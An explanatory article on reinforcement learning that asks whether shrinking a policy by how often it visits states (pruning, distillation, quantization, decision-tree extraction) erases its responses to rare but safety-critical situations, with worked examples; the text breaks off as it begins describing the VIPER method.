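# Does simplifying an AI policy by how often it visits states erase its responses to rare dangers?

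## Policies, states and the ways of making a policy smaller

A driving agent that drives mostly on motorways almost never meets a pedestrian, yet braking for one may be the most important thing it does. Engineers often need to make such an agent's decision rule smaller, and one natural way is to keep what the agent does in common situations and discard the rest. The question is whether the smaller rule would still make the agent brake for a pedestrian.

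The decision rule is called a policy. Most research on shrinking policies comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Working out what a smaller policy has lost requires a model of the situations it acts in and a measure of how often each one occurs.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines it by five parts. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations the agent can face, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward r(s, a) is the payoff for that step, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward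 now. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Start it in some state, let it run, and the result is a trajectory: a state, an action, a reward, the next state, and so on. The return of that trajectory is its total discounted reward,

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

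A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9 and to 100 when γ = 0.99. Most trajectories depend partly on chance, so performance is usually scored by the average return over many runs.

In Rawat's running example, a machine is either good or worn, and at each inspection the owner can keep it or replace it. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn half the time. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine costs 0.5 and always gives a good one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one. Its expected return, starting from a good machine, is about 5.34.

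Real agents rarely observe the state directly. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) worked with a small simulated car that receives only camera frames. Pedestrians leave its field of view halfway across the road, and a stop sign is visible long before the stop line but not at it. Their system therefore estimates what is around the car and gives the policy a summary of 29 numbers, which serves as the state.

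### How often a policy visits a state

Visitation frequency has two usual definitions. One is a reach probability. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines it for a set of target states as the probability that a run from a given starting state, under a given policy, enters the set within k steps, where k may be infinite. This probability ignores how long the run stays in the set and how often it returns. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, use a variant that counts only the runs that go on to reach a chosen goal. They also remark that in large models a policy reaches most states with only a very small probability, so most states are rare in this sense.

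The other definition is the discounted share of time that a run spends in a state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(S₀ = s) + γ P(S₁ = s) + γ² P(S₂ = s) + …]

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares of all states add up to one. For runs of fixed length, one can instead average the probabilities over the steps without discounting, as Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*.

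The two measures can differ on how rare a state is. Rawat compares the best policy for the machine with a cautious maintenance crew that replaces it at nine inspections in ten, whatever its condition. Starting from a good machine, the worn state takes up about 31% of discounted time under the best policy and about 4.7% under the crew. Yet with unlimited time, both are certain to reach the worn state eventually. Within ten steps, the probability of reaching it is above 99.9% under the best policy and about 40% under the crew. Calling a state "rare" therefore means little without naming the measure and, for a reach probability, the length of the run.

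The discounted share is also tied to the performance score, because the expected return equals the sum over states of d(s) times the reward the policy collects there, divided by (1 − γ). For the machine, that is (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.5) × 10, which matches the 5.34 up to rounding. Each state therefore counts toward the average in proportion to its visits. Rawat observes that when errors are weighted this way, those at rarely visited states "barely register". A mistake in a state that takes up a millionth of the time must lose a very large amount of reward to change the average noticeably.

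Both measures describe a state under a particular policy in a particular environment, so changing the policy or the environment changes them. The comparison with the crew changed only the policy. If only the environment changes, so that a good machine wears out one time in twenty instead of one time in two, the worn state's share under the same keep-and-replace policy falls from 31% to about 4.3%. Similarly, if the driving agent moves from the motorway to a town centre, it meets pedestrians routinely even though its policy is the same.

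This matters for simplification because the simplified policy has its own visitation frequencies, which counts from the original policy may not match. Irfan and colleagues point out that a driving policy's actions affect what it sees next, so one slightly different steering action changes the next camera frame, and the car may then drift into a trajectory that the original would never have followed. A car that holds its lane well is rarely half on the hard shoulder, but a slightly worse copy may end up there often.

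To count visits, researchers must also decide which observations belong to the same state. Camera images and continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so researchers group similar ones. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) rounds the measurements in a pole-balancing task to at most two decimal places and shrinks each Atari video game frame to 18 by 14 pixels. Grouping can hide rare dangers. If a frame with a distant pedestrian is grouped with frames of the same road empty, it gets the same visit count as the empty road.

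### Four ways of making a policy smaller

Modern policies are mostly neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes pruning, distillation and quantization as complementary ways to shrink a network, and engineers can apply all three to the same one. Rewriting a policy as a decision tree is a bigger change because it replaces the network entirely.

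Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its output. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. It can remove most of a network's weights, but the gaps are irregular and do not by themselves save any computation. Structured pruning removes whole units, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. Irfan and colleagues scored the units of their driving policy by the size of their connections and cut two layers from 256 units each to 64, which reduced the network from 73,986 parameters to 6,210. They did not use states or visit counts in the score. Pouget and colleagues use "pruning" in a different sense, for decisions rather than parts of a network. In some states, they replace the policy's action with a default, such as repeating the previous action.

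Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) had a trained teacher play Atari games and stored each frame with the teacher's estimated value for every available action. They converted these values into probabilities and trained the student to match them. Over ten games, students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters scored about as well as their teachers, and the smallest, at 4% of the size, averaged 84% of the teacher's score. The training data came entirely from the teacher's own play, so the student was trained on states in roughly the proportions in which the teacher visited them, even though nobody had chosen visit frequency as a criterion.

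Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A network normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. With 3 bits, a weight can take only eight values, and with 2 bits only four, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. Engineers can do this after training, or train with the rounding already in place so that the network adapts to it. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained with rounding on five simulated robot-control tasks and matched full-precision policies with 2 or 3 bits per weight. They counted a policy as a match if its average return fell within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. Rounding the inputs did more damage than rounding the inner weights, which they attributed to the network no longer being able to tell similar sensor readings apart. This is the main concern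 for rare dangers, because two situations that call for different actions can become the same input.

A decision tree replaces the network with a chain of simple tests, such as whether the nearest object is closer than 20 metres and, if so, whether it is moving into the lane. Each answer leads to another test or to an action. The usual way to build the tree is a form of distillation in which one records what the network does in many states, then fits a tree to the record. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used 100,000 recorded state-action pairs from 1,000 runs and chose the tree, up to a set depth, whose actions differed from the network's on the fewest pairs. Every pair counts equally under this criterion, so a state that occurs twice in the record counts only twice, however dangerous it is.

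### Why people do it

The obvious reasons to make a policy smaller are to save memory and to make it faster. A car or a drone carries its own computer, and cost, power and heat limit how capable that computer can be. In figures collected by Kresse and Lampert, driving tasks commonly need a response within 100 milliseconds, the inner control loop of a robot arm or quadcopter may need one within a few milliseconds, and controllers for fusion plasma have at most 100 microseconds. Small drones run on a few watts, while a single high-end graphics processor can draw up to 700 watts. Kresse and Lampert's quantized policies took microseconds and microjoules per action on a cheap programmable chip.

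Readability is another reason, though not every tree is readable. The trees in the multi-agent study had about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15 tests and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Even 1,800 nested conditions are too many for a person to take in at one sitting. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, make the same complaint about extracted trees in general. They trim the trees further, rerunning the policy after each edit and keeping the edit only if the return does not drop appreciably.

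The remaining reason is verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy satisfies some property in every state the proof covers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) timed such proofs on randomly generated questions about policies, and found results consistent with an earlier claim that verification time falls exponentially as networks become simpler. Verification can also reveal failures that do not show up in a policy's score. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree that earned perfect reward on a toy version of the game Pong, but their verification procedure found a case in which the tree loses. They had to lengthen the paddle slightly before they could prove that the tree never loses.

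Some people simplify policies to make them safer, so a simplification that removes a safety response works against their purpose. A proof about the smaller policy still holds, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to write down, and choosing questions that cover all the risks is an open problem, according to the 2025 study.

### Rare critical states

The pedestrian on the motorway is a state that is both rare and critical, and these two properties are independent. A state is rare if the policy seldom reaches it in the environment where it operates, and critical if a wrong action there can make the outcome much worse. Bastani and colleagues give the extreme case, in which one wrong action forfeits all later reward. Their example is the pole-balancing task, where a cart has to keep a pole upright and the policy earns nothing more once the pole hits the ground. In the same task,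 Pouget and colleagues found that the pole spends most of its time near the centre, while the policy's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling.

A rare critical state is one with low visitation frequency and high criticality for safety. The definition specifies safety because the reward may leave out some of what people care about. A state can decide a game's score without endangering anyone, and a person in the road matters even if the designers gave the reward no term for pedestrians. Rarity and criticality can each occur without the other.

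| | Critical | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | A red light at a busy junction on the way to work | Two free spaces, equally good, in the office car park |
| **Rare** | A pedestrian on the motorway | Two open toll booths on a road the car takes once a year |

Simplifying a policy by frequency handles three of these cells well. It keeps the response to the red light, which comes up every day. It can replace the responses to the car park and the toll booths with any sensible default, because the choice of action there matters little.

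The table depends on which mistakes are considered. At motorway speed, turning the wheel hard is disastrous even on an empty road, so if every possible action counts as a potential mistake, nearly every moment of driving is critical. For a simplified policy, it is more useful to compare the original action with the one the smaller policy would take instead.

Rarity is also a rate, so a rare event matters more the more a policy is used. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian on the motorway in one trip out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 trips has about a 99% chance of including no such encounter, but a fleet that makes a million trips a day will have about ten of them daily.

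## What it means to simplify by visitation frequency

An engineer can run the driving agent many times and count how often it visits each state. The engineer can then use the counts as a cut-off, keeping the decisions for states above a chosen count and dropping the rest. The counts can also serve as weights, which make decisions for common states more likely to survive than those for rare states, without a fixed threshold. Engineers also often fit the smaller policy to recordings of ordinary runs, which can weight it by frequency without any counting, because common states fill most of the recordings.

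### Cutting off at a visit count

A simple cut-off comes from Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. They turn a neural network policy into a table with a row for each small group of similar states and a column for each group of similar actions. Such tables grow very large, so they run the policy, count its visits, and delete the rows it never visited. Write ρ(s) for the number of visits to state s in the sampled runs, N(s, a) for the number of times the policy took action a there, and b for the number of available actions. The pruned policy is then

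π_pruned(a | s) = N(s, a) / ρ(s), if ρ(s) > 0

π_pruned(a | s) = 1 / b, if ρ(s) = 0

If the runs passed through a state 40 times and the policy braked on 38 of them, the pruned policy brakes there with 95% probability. In a state the runs never visited, it picks each action with equal probability, even if the original network would certainly have braked.

Mazoure and colleagues describe the rule as a threshold on visits, but they set the threshold to zero in all their experiments, so no visited state lost its row. Pruning still removed between 94% and 98% of the table's parameters on Pendulum, a task in which a motor must swing a pendulum up and hold it there. Many of the removed rows were probably useless, because the standard version of the task describes the pendulum by its speed and the cosine and sine of its angle, and most combinations of a cosine and a sine correspond to no angle.

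A count of zero does not prove that a state is unreachable, however. If each run reaches a state with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Mazoure and colleagues counted visits over 200 runs, whereas it would take about 69,000 trips to have an even chance of recording a pedestrian who appears on one trip in 100,000. What a zero threshold removes therefore depends heavily on how long the engineer was willing to sample. (The method comes with a theorem limiting the loss of average return, which is a different matter from keeping any particular response.)

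Ringer and Tokic apply a cut-off to the nodes of a decision tree, by rank instead of by count. In each round they run the policy, record how often it passes through each node, and try removing the least-visited batch. They assume that nodes that matter less to performance are visited less, but concede that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward, so they check the average return after every edit. If a batch fails the check, they split it in half and try each half, until they protect only the nodes that the return depends on. A rare response therefore survives only if situations that need it happen to come up often enough in the test runs to affect the average.

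### Weighting decisions by importance

Brázdil and colleagues developed their method for verification. They start with a mathematical model of a system, such as a network protocol, and a policy that steers the model towards a chosen target, typically an error. The policy represents everything the protocol's designers do not control, such as the order in which devices act. Someone who wants to fix the protocol needs to read that policy, but as a plain list it may run to tens of thousands of states.

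They first compute a policy that reaches the target with nearly the highest possible probability, allowing several actions in a state when they are equally good. Then they give each state an importance:

Imp(s) = P(the run visits s, given that it reaches the target)

A state has importance 1 if it is on every route to the target, and 0 if no run reaches the target from it, however often the policy visits it. The estimates come from simulating the policy until 10,000 runs have reached the target, then counting how many of those runs pass through each state.

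That count sets how many times the state's decisions appear in the training data. Each entry pairs the state with one available action and labels the action good or bad. A state visited in 9,000 of the runs contributes 9,000 copies of each pair, while a state visited in 12 contributes 12. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree by choosing tests that separate the good pairs from the bad.

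The loss happens when the algorithm merges any leaf that holds fewer than M entries with its neighbours, where M is a adjustable minimum leaf size. With M at 100, a pair with 12 copies cannot have its own leaf. It keeps its label only if it shares a leaf with other pairs that mostly have the same label. Raising M makes the tree smaller, so Brázdil and colleagues search for the largest M at which the tree's policy still reaches the target with a probability within 1% of the best possible. In all their examples, the error stayed around 1% until the tree shrank below a certain size, then rose quickly.

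The experiments used four kinds of model. In *firewire*, the target is that two devices on a network agree on which is in charge. In *investor*, the target is a sale of shares above a set value. The *mer* protocol is supposed to stop two users from accessing two resources at the same time, and the target is that it fails. The *zeroconf* protocol lets devices choose their own network addresses, and the target is an unresolved conflict. The last three columns give the number of nodes in the smallest tree found under different ways of building the training data.

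| Model | Best probability of reaching the target | States in the explicit list | Weighted by visits, runs that reach the target | Weighted by visits, all runs | Each visited state once, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 1.000 | 479,834 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| investor | 0.958 | 28,151 | 27 | 25 | 37 |
| mer_17M | 0.200 | 1,887 | 17 | 33 | none |
| mer_big | 0.200 | 1,894 | 19 | 23 | none |
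| zeroconf | 0.009 | 60,463 | 7 | 7 | 17 |

For the two *mer* models, the full list did not fit in memory, so the count comes from a method that explores only the states its simulations reach. The entries marked "none" presumably mean that no tree met the 1% limit.

The reduction for *zeroconf* is the most striking, from 60,463 listed states to 7 nodes, with an error of about 0.1%. A person can read the tree and see that a conflict goes unresolved when a device detects it too late. The *mer* tree pointed to a command that sometimes grants a user access by mistake. The two resources are in use together only at a later step, so someone who looked only at the last action before the failure would have missed the cause.

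### What conditioning on the target changes

The only difference between the fourth and fifth columns is whether the visit counts come from the runs that reach the target or from all runs. Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two can be:

Imp(s) = P(visit s) × P(reach the target, given a visit to s) / P(reach the target)

Conditioning on reaching the target multiplies the probability of visiting a state s by P(reach the target | visit s) / P(reach the target). This factor is at most 1 / P(reach the target). Using the best probabilities in the table, that limit is 1 for *firewire*, about 1.04 for *investor*, 5 for *mer* and about 111 for *zeroconf*. Conditioning can therefore raise a state's weight substantially only if the target is rare.

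The tree sizes only partly fit this. In *mer_17M*, where four runs in five never reach the error, the tree needs 33 nodes with plain visit probability and 17 with the conditional version. The extra nodes probably cover runs that never reach the error. In *investor*, plain visit probability gives the slightly smaller tree, with 25 nodes against 27, but the two measures are almost the same there and chance in the simulated runs could explain the difference. The conditional version could have helped most in *Zeroconf*, but the tree has 7 nodes with either measure.

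These sizes also understate the danger, because Brázdil and colleagues held every tree to the same error limit. A tree that had lost the route to the target would have failed the check, and they would have lowered M. Without that check, it matters more whether visits are counted over all runs or only over runs that reach the target. A *zeroconf* state that lies on every run to the conflict and on no other run would turn up about 90 times in 10,000 runs of all kinds, but 10,000 times in 10,000 runs that end in a conflict. With M at 100, the first count is too small to secure a leaf for the state's decision, while the second is more than enough. Simplifying by unconditional frequency can therefore drop the decisions that lead to a rare event, which frequency conditional on that event would keep.

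Keeping the decisions that lead to an error helps with debugging, but a safe controller needs the decisions that prevent one. Brázdil and colleagues write that their results carry over directly to designing controllers, which is formally true if the target is something desirable. But the obvious target for a driving agent is to arrive, and nearly every trip does. Conditioning on arrival therefore changes almost nothing, as with *investor*, and the pedestrian still has a weight of about one in 100,000. Conditioning can even do harm. A car whose engine has permanently failed will not arrive, so every state after the failure has importance zero, including the one in which the car can still choose between the hard shoulder and the live lane.

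To keep the braking response, the engineer could condition on trips in which the car meets a pedestrian and passes safely. The states just before and during the encounter would then have importance close to 1. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of and can simulate.

### How much error the check allows

In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) present a tool that builds on this line of work, and they call the 2015 weighting "aggressive". Under that weighting, a state that the simulations never visit gets weight zero, so the tree may do anything there. The finished policy can therefore exceed its error limit, as it sometimes did when they reimplemented the method. Their own version gives every unsampled state a weight of one millionth. It then computes exactly how well the finished tree performs, and simplifies less if the tree falls short. They also offer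 weights that ignore visits, such as the difference in outcome between a state's best and worst actions.

The exact check is an improvement, but it applies to the value from the starting state, which averages over everything that can happen from there. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides downhill on one move in ten. A tree that reproduces the best policy everywhere has 33 nodes. Removing choices that cannot affect the outcome, including those in states the best policy never reaches, leaves 21 nodes without lowering the probability of success. Allowing that probability to fall by up to 0.001 leaves 5 nodes, and the robot goes up to the edge, then right, then down. This route carries some extra risk of sliding into an obstacle, which the tolerance is meant to allow.

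In another example, two stations share a communication line and have to deliver their messages quickly. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the tree has 5 nodes, with a branch for what to do when messages collide. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 cuts the tree to 3 nodes and removes that branch. Message collisions don't hurt anyone, but a policy could lose its response to a pedestrian in the same way.

Much also depends on whether the tolerance is relative or absolute. The 1% limit of Brázdil and colleagues is relative, so for *zeroconf*, which has a target probability of 0.009, it allows an error of 0.00009. Kinská and colleagues use an absolute difference, and an absolute tolerance of 0.01 would be larger than the entire probability. If the highest achievable probability is below the tolerance, their pruning procedure returns a trivial tree. Similarly, if a car meets a pedestrian on one trip in 100,000,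 a policy that no longer brakes for pedestrians lowers the probability of a safe trip by at most 0.00001, a hundredth of what an absolute tolerance of 0.001 would allow.

### Weighting that nobody chose

Ordinary distillation produces frequency weights as a by-product. The student is trained to make its average mismatch with the teacher as small as possible over N recorded states. If state s occurs n(s) times in the recording, and ℓ(s) is the mismatch there, then

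(1/N) × [ℓ(s₁) + ℓ(s₂) + … + ℓ(s_N)] = Σ (n(s)/N) × ℓ(s)

where the sum on the right runs over the distinct states. Each state's weight is its share of the recording. In the experiments of Rusu and colleagues, the teacher played 500 hours of a game for each student at 15 decisions a second, which makes 27 million decisions. A state that takes up a millionth of the playing time would appear about 27 times.

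The weights matter only if the student can't match its teacher in every recorded state. If it can, the mismatch is zero everywhere, whatever the weights. A student too small to match the teacher everywhere will make errors somewhere, and errors in rare states add the least to the weighted mismatch.

Rusu and colleagues slightly widened the range of recorded states by making the teacher choose 5% of its actions at random. This adds states that a slip can lead to, such as a car drifting towards the edge of its lane. It does little for states that are rare because of the environment, since random steering doesn't make pedestrians more likely to appear on the motorway. The recording also included only the teacher's runs, so it could miss states that only the student's mistakes lead to.

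The loss also did little to make up for a state's rarity when the stakes there were high. Rusu and colleagues turned the teacher's action values into probabilities by dividing them by 0.01 before exponentiating. With two actions, a difference in value of 0.1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the better one, and a difference of 10 makes the target only negligibly more certain. The student is therefore trained towards almost the same target whether the wrong action would be slightly worse or would lose the game.

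### What the policy does instead

Dropping a decision does not leave the agent without an action, and the fallback behaviour determines how much the loss matters.

The fallback may be a random action, as in Mazoure and colleagues' rule. Kinská and colleagues also use a random action when the one their tree recommends is unavailable in the current state. At a tolerance of 0.01, their tool reduced 18 of 38 benchmark models to a single node, which means "always take this action, or a random one if you can't". Random choice is harmless where every action leads to the same result, as in *firewire*, where the devices reach an agreement whatever they do. It works poorly when a car approaches a pedestrian, because the car would pick a new action at random at every step, braking at some steps and accelerating or swerving at others.

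Pouget and colleagues mostly had the policy repeat its previous action by default. This suits tasks in which consecutive steps are similar, but a car that repeats its previous action when it meets a pedestrian keeps driving at full speed. When they used random actions instead, the results were similar or slightly worse, and they concluded that the choice of default did not affect their findings. Those findings concern how much of its average score the policy keeps. In a rare critical state, the choice of default could decide the outcome without changing the average.

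An engineer can also choose one safe action in advance, such as slowing to a stop. The original response is lost in this case too, but the car may still avoid the harm, even in a state that nobody recorded. For this to work, the system has to detect that it is in a state with no kept decision, which is easy with a table of visited states and much harder with a network that returns an answer for any input. The action also has to be safe wherever the system uses it, and stopping is a bad response when a lorry is close behind.

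Decision trees and student networks usually have no separate fallback, so they generalize. A tree assigns every state to a leaf, and when the states in a leaf call for different actions, Kinská and colleagues choose one by weighted vote. If the weights are visit counts, a rare state gets the action that suits its common neighbours. A view of a distant pedestrian that shares a leaf with thousands of views of empty road gets "hold speed". But if the car often brakes for stationary vehicles, and the tree's tests pick out any obstacle ahead, it will also brake for the pedestrian, even if the recording never contained that response. Whether generalization helps depends on which common states the rare one resembles, and visit counts don't measure that.

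### Pruning weights and merging states

Irfan and colleagues pruned their driving policy by cutting the network's smallest connections. This is not frequency-based simplification, because it takes no account of states, so it can damage common and rare responses alike. If engineers then retrain the pruned network on recorded runs, frequency does matter, because retraining averages over the recording and so weights each state by its number of visits, just as distillation does.

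Merging similar states is also a separate operation. It requires no visit counts and can remove a policy's response even in the most frequently visited states. In practice, the two operations can be combined. Before Mazoure and colleagues prune anything, they divide each measurement into bins that hold equal numbers of visits. The bins are narrow where visits are common and wide where they are rare, so a rare state may share a row with quite different ones. If the policy has visited any of those states, the row stays above the cut-off, but merging may already have erased the rare state's own response.

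## Why a frequently visited state need not be an important one

Visit counts measure how often a policy faces a decision, but not the consequences of a wrong choice. Let the action value Q(s, a) be the original policy's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. Let V(s) be its expected return from s when it takes its own action there. If a simplified policy takes action a′ instead, that mistake lowers the expected return by V(s) − Q(s, a′).

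Bastani and colleagues prove that, for runs of a fixed length, these costs add up exactly to the loss in average return:

loss of average return = Σ (expected visits to s by the simplified policy) × [V(s) − Q(s, a′)]

The sum runs over all states. (Strictly, the values also depend on how many steps remain in the run.)

Suppose a slightly clumsy steering action lowers the return by 0.001 and comes up once on every trip, while failing to brake for a pedestrian lowers it by 100 and comes up once in 100,000 trips. Each mistake lowers the average return by 0.001 per trip. Ranking by visits makes the steering decision 100,000 times as important as the braking decision, while ranking by the loss from each mistake reverses that ratio. Researchers who rank decisions by importance mostly mean how much worse a mistake makes things once the state has come up.

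### Which wrong action?

The loss depends on a′, which nobody knows until the simplified policy exists, so each measure of importance rests on an assumption about it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects moments of a policy's behaviour to show to people. HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the difference between its highest and lowest action values. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the difference between the highest and the second highest. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average action value from the highest.

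These choices can give very different answers. The table applies them to invented action values for a car on a motorway.

| | Empty road | Pedestrian ahead, next lane blocked | Pedestrian ahead, next lane free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of holding speed | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Value of braking | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Value of changing lane | 9 | −90 | 8 |
| Value of turning the wheel hard | −90 | −90 | −90 |
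| Best minus worst | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| Best minus average | 25.5 | 73.5 | 49 |
| Best minus holding speed | 0 | 98 | 98 |

Best minus worst ranks the empty road first because it counts the hard turn. Best minus second best gives the last pedestrian a score of zero because braking and changing lane work equally well. Best minus average gets the order right here, but it depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Adding ten slightly different hard turns would bring the three scores much closer together. The bottom row compares the best action with the one a simplified policy would take if its fallback were to hold speed. It is the only row that scores the empty road zero and both pedestrians high.

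Another option is to consider only small mistakes. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), which covers policies learned from demonstrations, scores a state by the worst outcome that a small disturbance to the demonstrated action can cause. This works well for quantization, where rounding often shifts an action only slightly. It works less well when a decision is dropped, since the fallback may be very different from the original action.

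### Critical states

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people judge when to trust a robot. They point out that on an empty highway, it makes little difference whether a car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side, but if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. They call states like the second one critical. A passenger who knows only that a car has driven a million miles without an accident can't tell which critical states it would mishandle.

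Huang and colleagues tested the idea with 60 participants and two policies for steering a simulated car on a highway. One policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640, but the second also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle. The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the 10% of states with the highest scores, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed some participants the top state from each group. Other participants watched a minute of ordinary driving or saw randomly chosen states. Those who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. Participants' reported trust differed in the same direction, but mostly not by a statistically significant amount. People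 therefore learned more about the policies from ten critical states than from a sample of what usually happens.

But the scores come from the policy's own estimates, so a danger that the policy hasn't learned about will score low. Huang and colleagues imagine a car whose policy rates stopping as critical when a pedestrian is on a crossing, but not when one steps into the road elsewhere. This matters less for simplification than for deciding whether to trust a policy, because simplification can't remove a response the policy never had. A bigger problem here is that a policy usually learns its action values from experience, and it has the least experience of rare states. Its estimates may therefore be poorest for the rare dangers, where an engineer most needs them.

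Huang and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no action values, the entropy of the policy's choice:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the policy is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. One study treated low entropy as a sign that a state is critical. This works only if training rewards the policy for acting randomly where the choice of action matters little, as it did in that study. Otherwise the policy may become nearly certain of its action everywhere, and every state looks critical. Even with that training, action values identified critical states more reliably than entropy did.

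*CARL* (2025), a method for training AI agents on tasks with many steps, does the opposite and treats high-entropy states as critical. The rationale is that an agent is uncertain when several options look plausible and the choice matters, and *CARL* reports clearly higher entropy in such states. One can therefore infer little about the stakes from a policy's certainty without knowing how the policy was trained.

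### Breaking decisions at random

Pouget and colleagues avoid using action values or probabilities by adapting a software debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localization. In debugging, a programmer runs a program on many tests and suspects the lines that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Pouget and colleagues similarly replace some of a policy's decisions with a default action and look for the replacements that are associated with failure.

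In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the default is to repeat the previous action, and a run passes if the pole stays up for all 200 steps. Each time a run enters a new state, there is a 40% chance that the policy will take the default action in that state for the rest of the run. Otherwise, it keeps its original action there. Pouget and colleagues generate 5,000 of these runs, which they call mutant executions. For each state, they then sort the runs that visited it into four groups, by whether the policy took the default or original action there and whether the run passed, and count the runs in each group.

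Suppose 1,000 runs visit a state in which the pole is centred and 100 visit one in which it is close to falling, with these invented counts:

| | Centred pole | Falling pole |
|---|---|---|
| Default action, run failed (DF) | 210 | 38 |
| Default action, run passed (DP) | 190 | 2 |
| Original action, run failed (OF) | 290 | 12 |
| Original action, run passed (OP) | 310 | 48 |

One of their four scoring formulas is Ochiai, which dates from a 1957 study of fish around Japan. Their definitions, read literally, make the original action the suspect, which would give important states low scores. With the default action as the suspect, the formula is

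score = DF / √[(DF + OF) × (DF + DP)]

The centred pole's Ochiai score is 210 / √(500 × 400), or about 0.47. The falling pole's is 38 / √(50 × 40), or about 0.85. The centred pole is visited ten times as often, so it would rank higher by visits, but the falling pole ranks well above it by Ochiai score.

The formula combines the proportion of failures that involved the default action with the proportion of default-action runs that failed. Multiplying all four counts by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on how often a state is visited. However, scores for rare states are noisy. A state visited in only one run, with the default action and a failure, gets a perfect score of 1. Another of the four formulas, Wong-II, is DF − DP, which does depend on visit frequency. It gives the falling pole a score of 36 and the centred pole 20, but if the falling pole had been visited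 a tenth as often, it would score about 4 and rank below the centred pole.

Pouget and colleagues found the same pattern in actual CartPole runs when they mapped visits and Ochiai scores by pole angle for moments when the cart and pole were moving fast.

Pouget and colleagues test a ranking by building "pruned policies". They begin with the default action everywhere, restore the original decisions from the top of the ranking downwards, and measure how quickly the reward recovers. In CartPole, the policy recovers 90% of its original reward with 31% of states restored, and it then uses its original decisions on only 22% of steps. In MiniGrid, where an agent has to find its way through a gap in a wall, the same recovery requires restoring 49% of states, and the policy uses its original decisions on 76% of steps. Recovering half the original reward in CartPole takes 6% of states, compared with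 46% if they are restored in random order. But at each point the researchers report whichever of their four formulas did best, which slightly overstates how well their method works.

### Counting states and counting steps

Pouget and colleagues compare their ranking with one based on how often the mutant runs visited each state. How well this frequency ranking performs depends on what one counts.

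Suppose 5% of the states account for 80% of the steps. Restoring the original policy in those states is likely to bring the reward back quickly, even though the other 95% still have the default action. This looks like an excellent result if we count states but a poor one if we count steps, because the policy takes the default action in only about one step in five. A ranking by importance can put rare states at the top, and restoring those increases the number of restored states but hardly changes the number of steps that follow the original policy.

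Whether to count steps or states depends on why someone is simplifying the policy. Steps are the better measure for a person who wants to know which decisions make a difference during a run. An engineer storing decisions in a table needs memory for each state, and by that measure the frequency ranking is hard to beat. Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, found that in the Atari game Bowling it recovered reward with fewer states than the fault-localization ranking or any of their own three rankings. Pouget and colleagues observed that the most visited states are not the most important, but ranking by frequency is still often a good way to save memory while keeping the average reward. Its effect on rare dangers is therefore a practical concern.

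Decisions that rank low in importance can still matter together. Pouget and colleagues compared their CartPole policy, which averages the maximum reward of 200, with a weaker one that averages 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states and about 64% of all states, but disagreed widely in the tenth visited most often. They concluded that the weaker policy had already learned the most important decisions and needed only fine-tuning in the others. If so, that fine-tuning would account for about half of the stronger policy's reward.

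### Letting the student act and the teacher correct

VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues use to extract decision trees, takes the cost of mistakes into account while building the smaller policy. It extends an earlier algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which lets the student act and has the teacher label the states it reaches. The training data then include states that only the student's mistakes lead to. VIPER works as follows:

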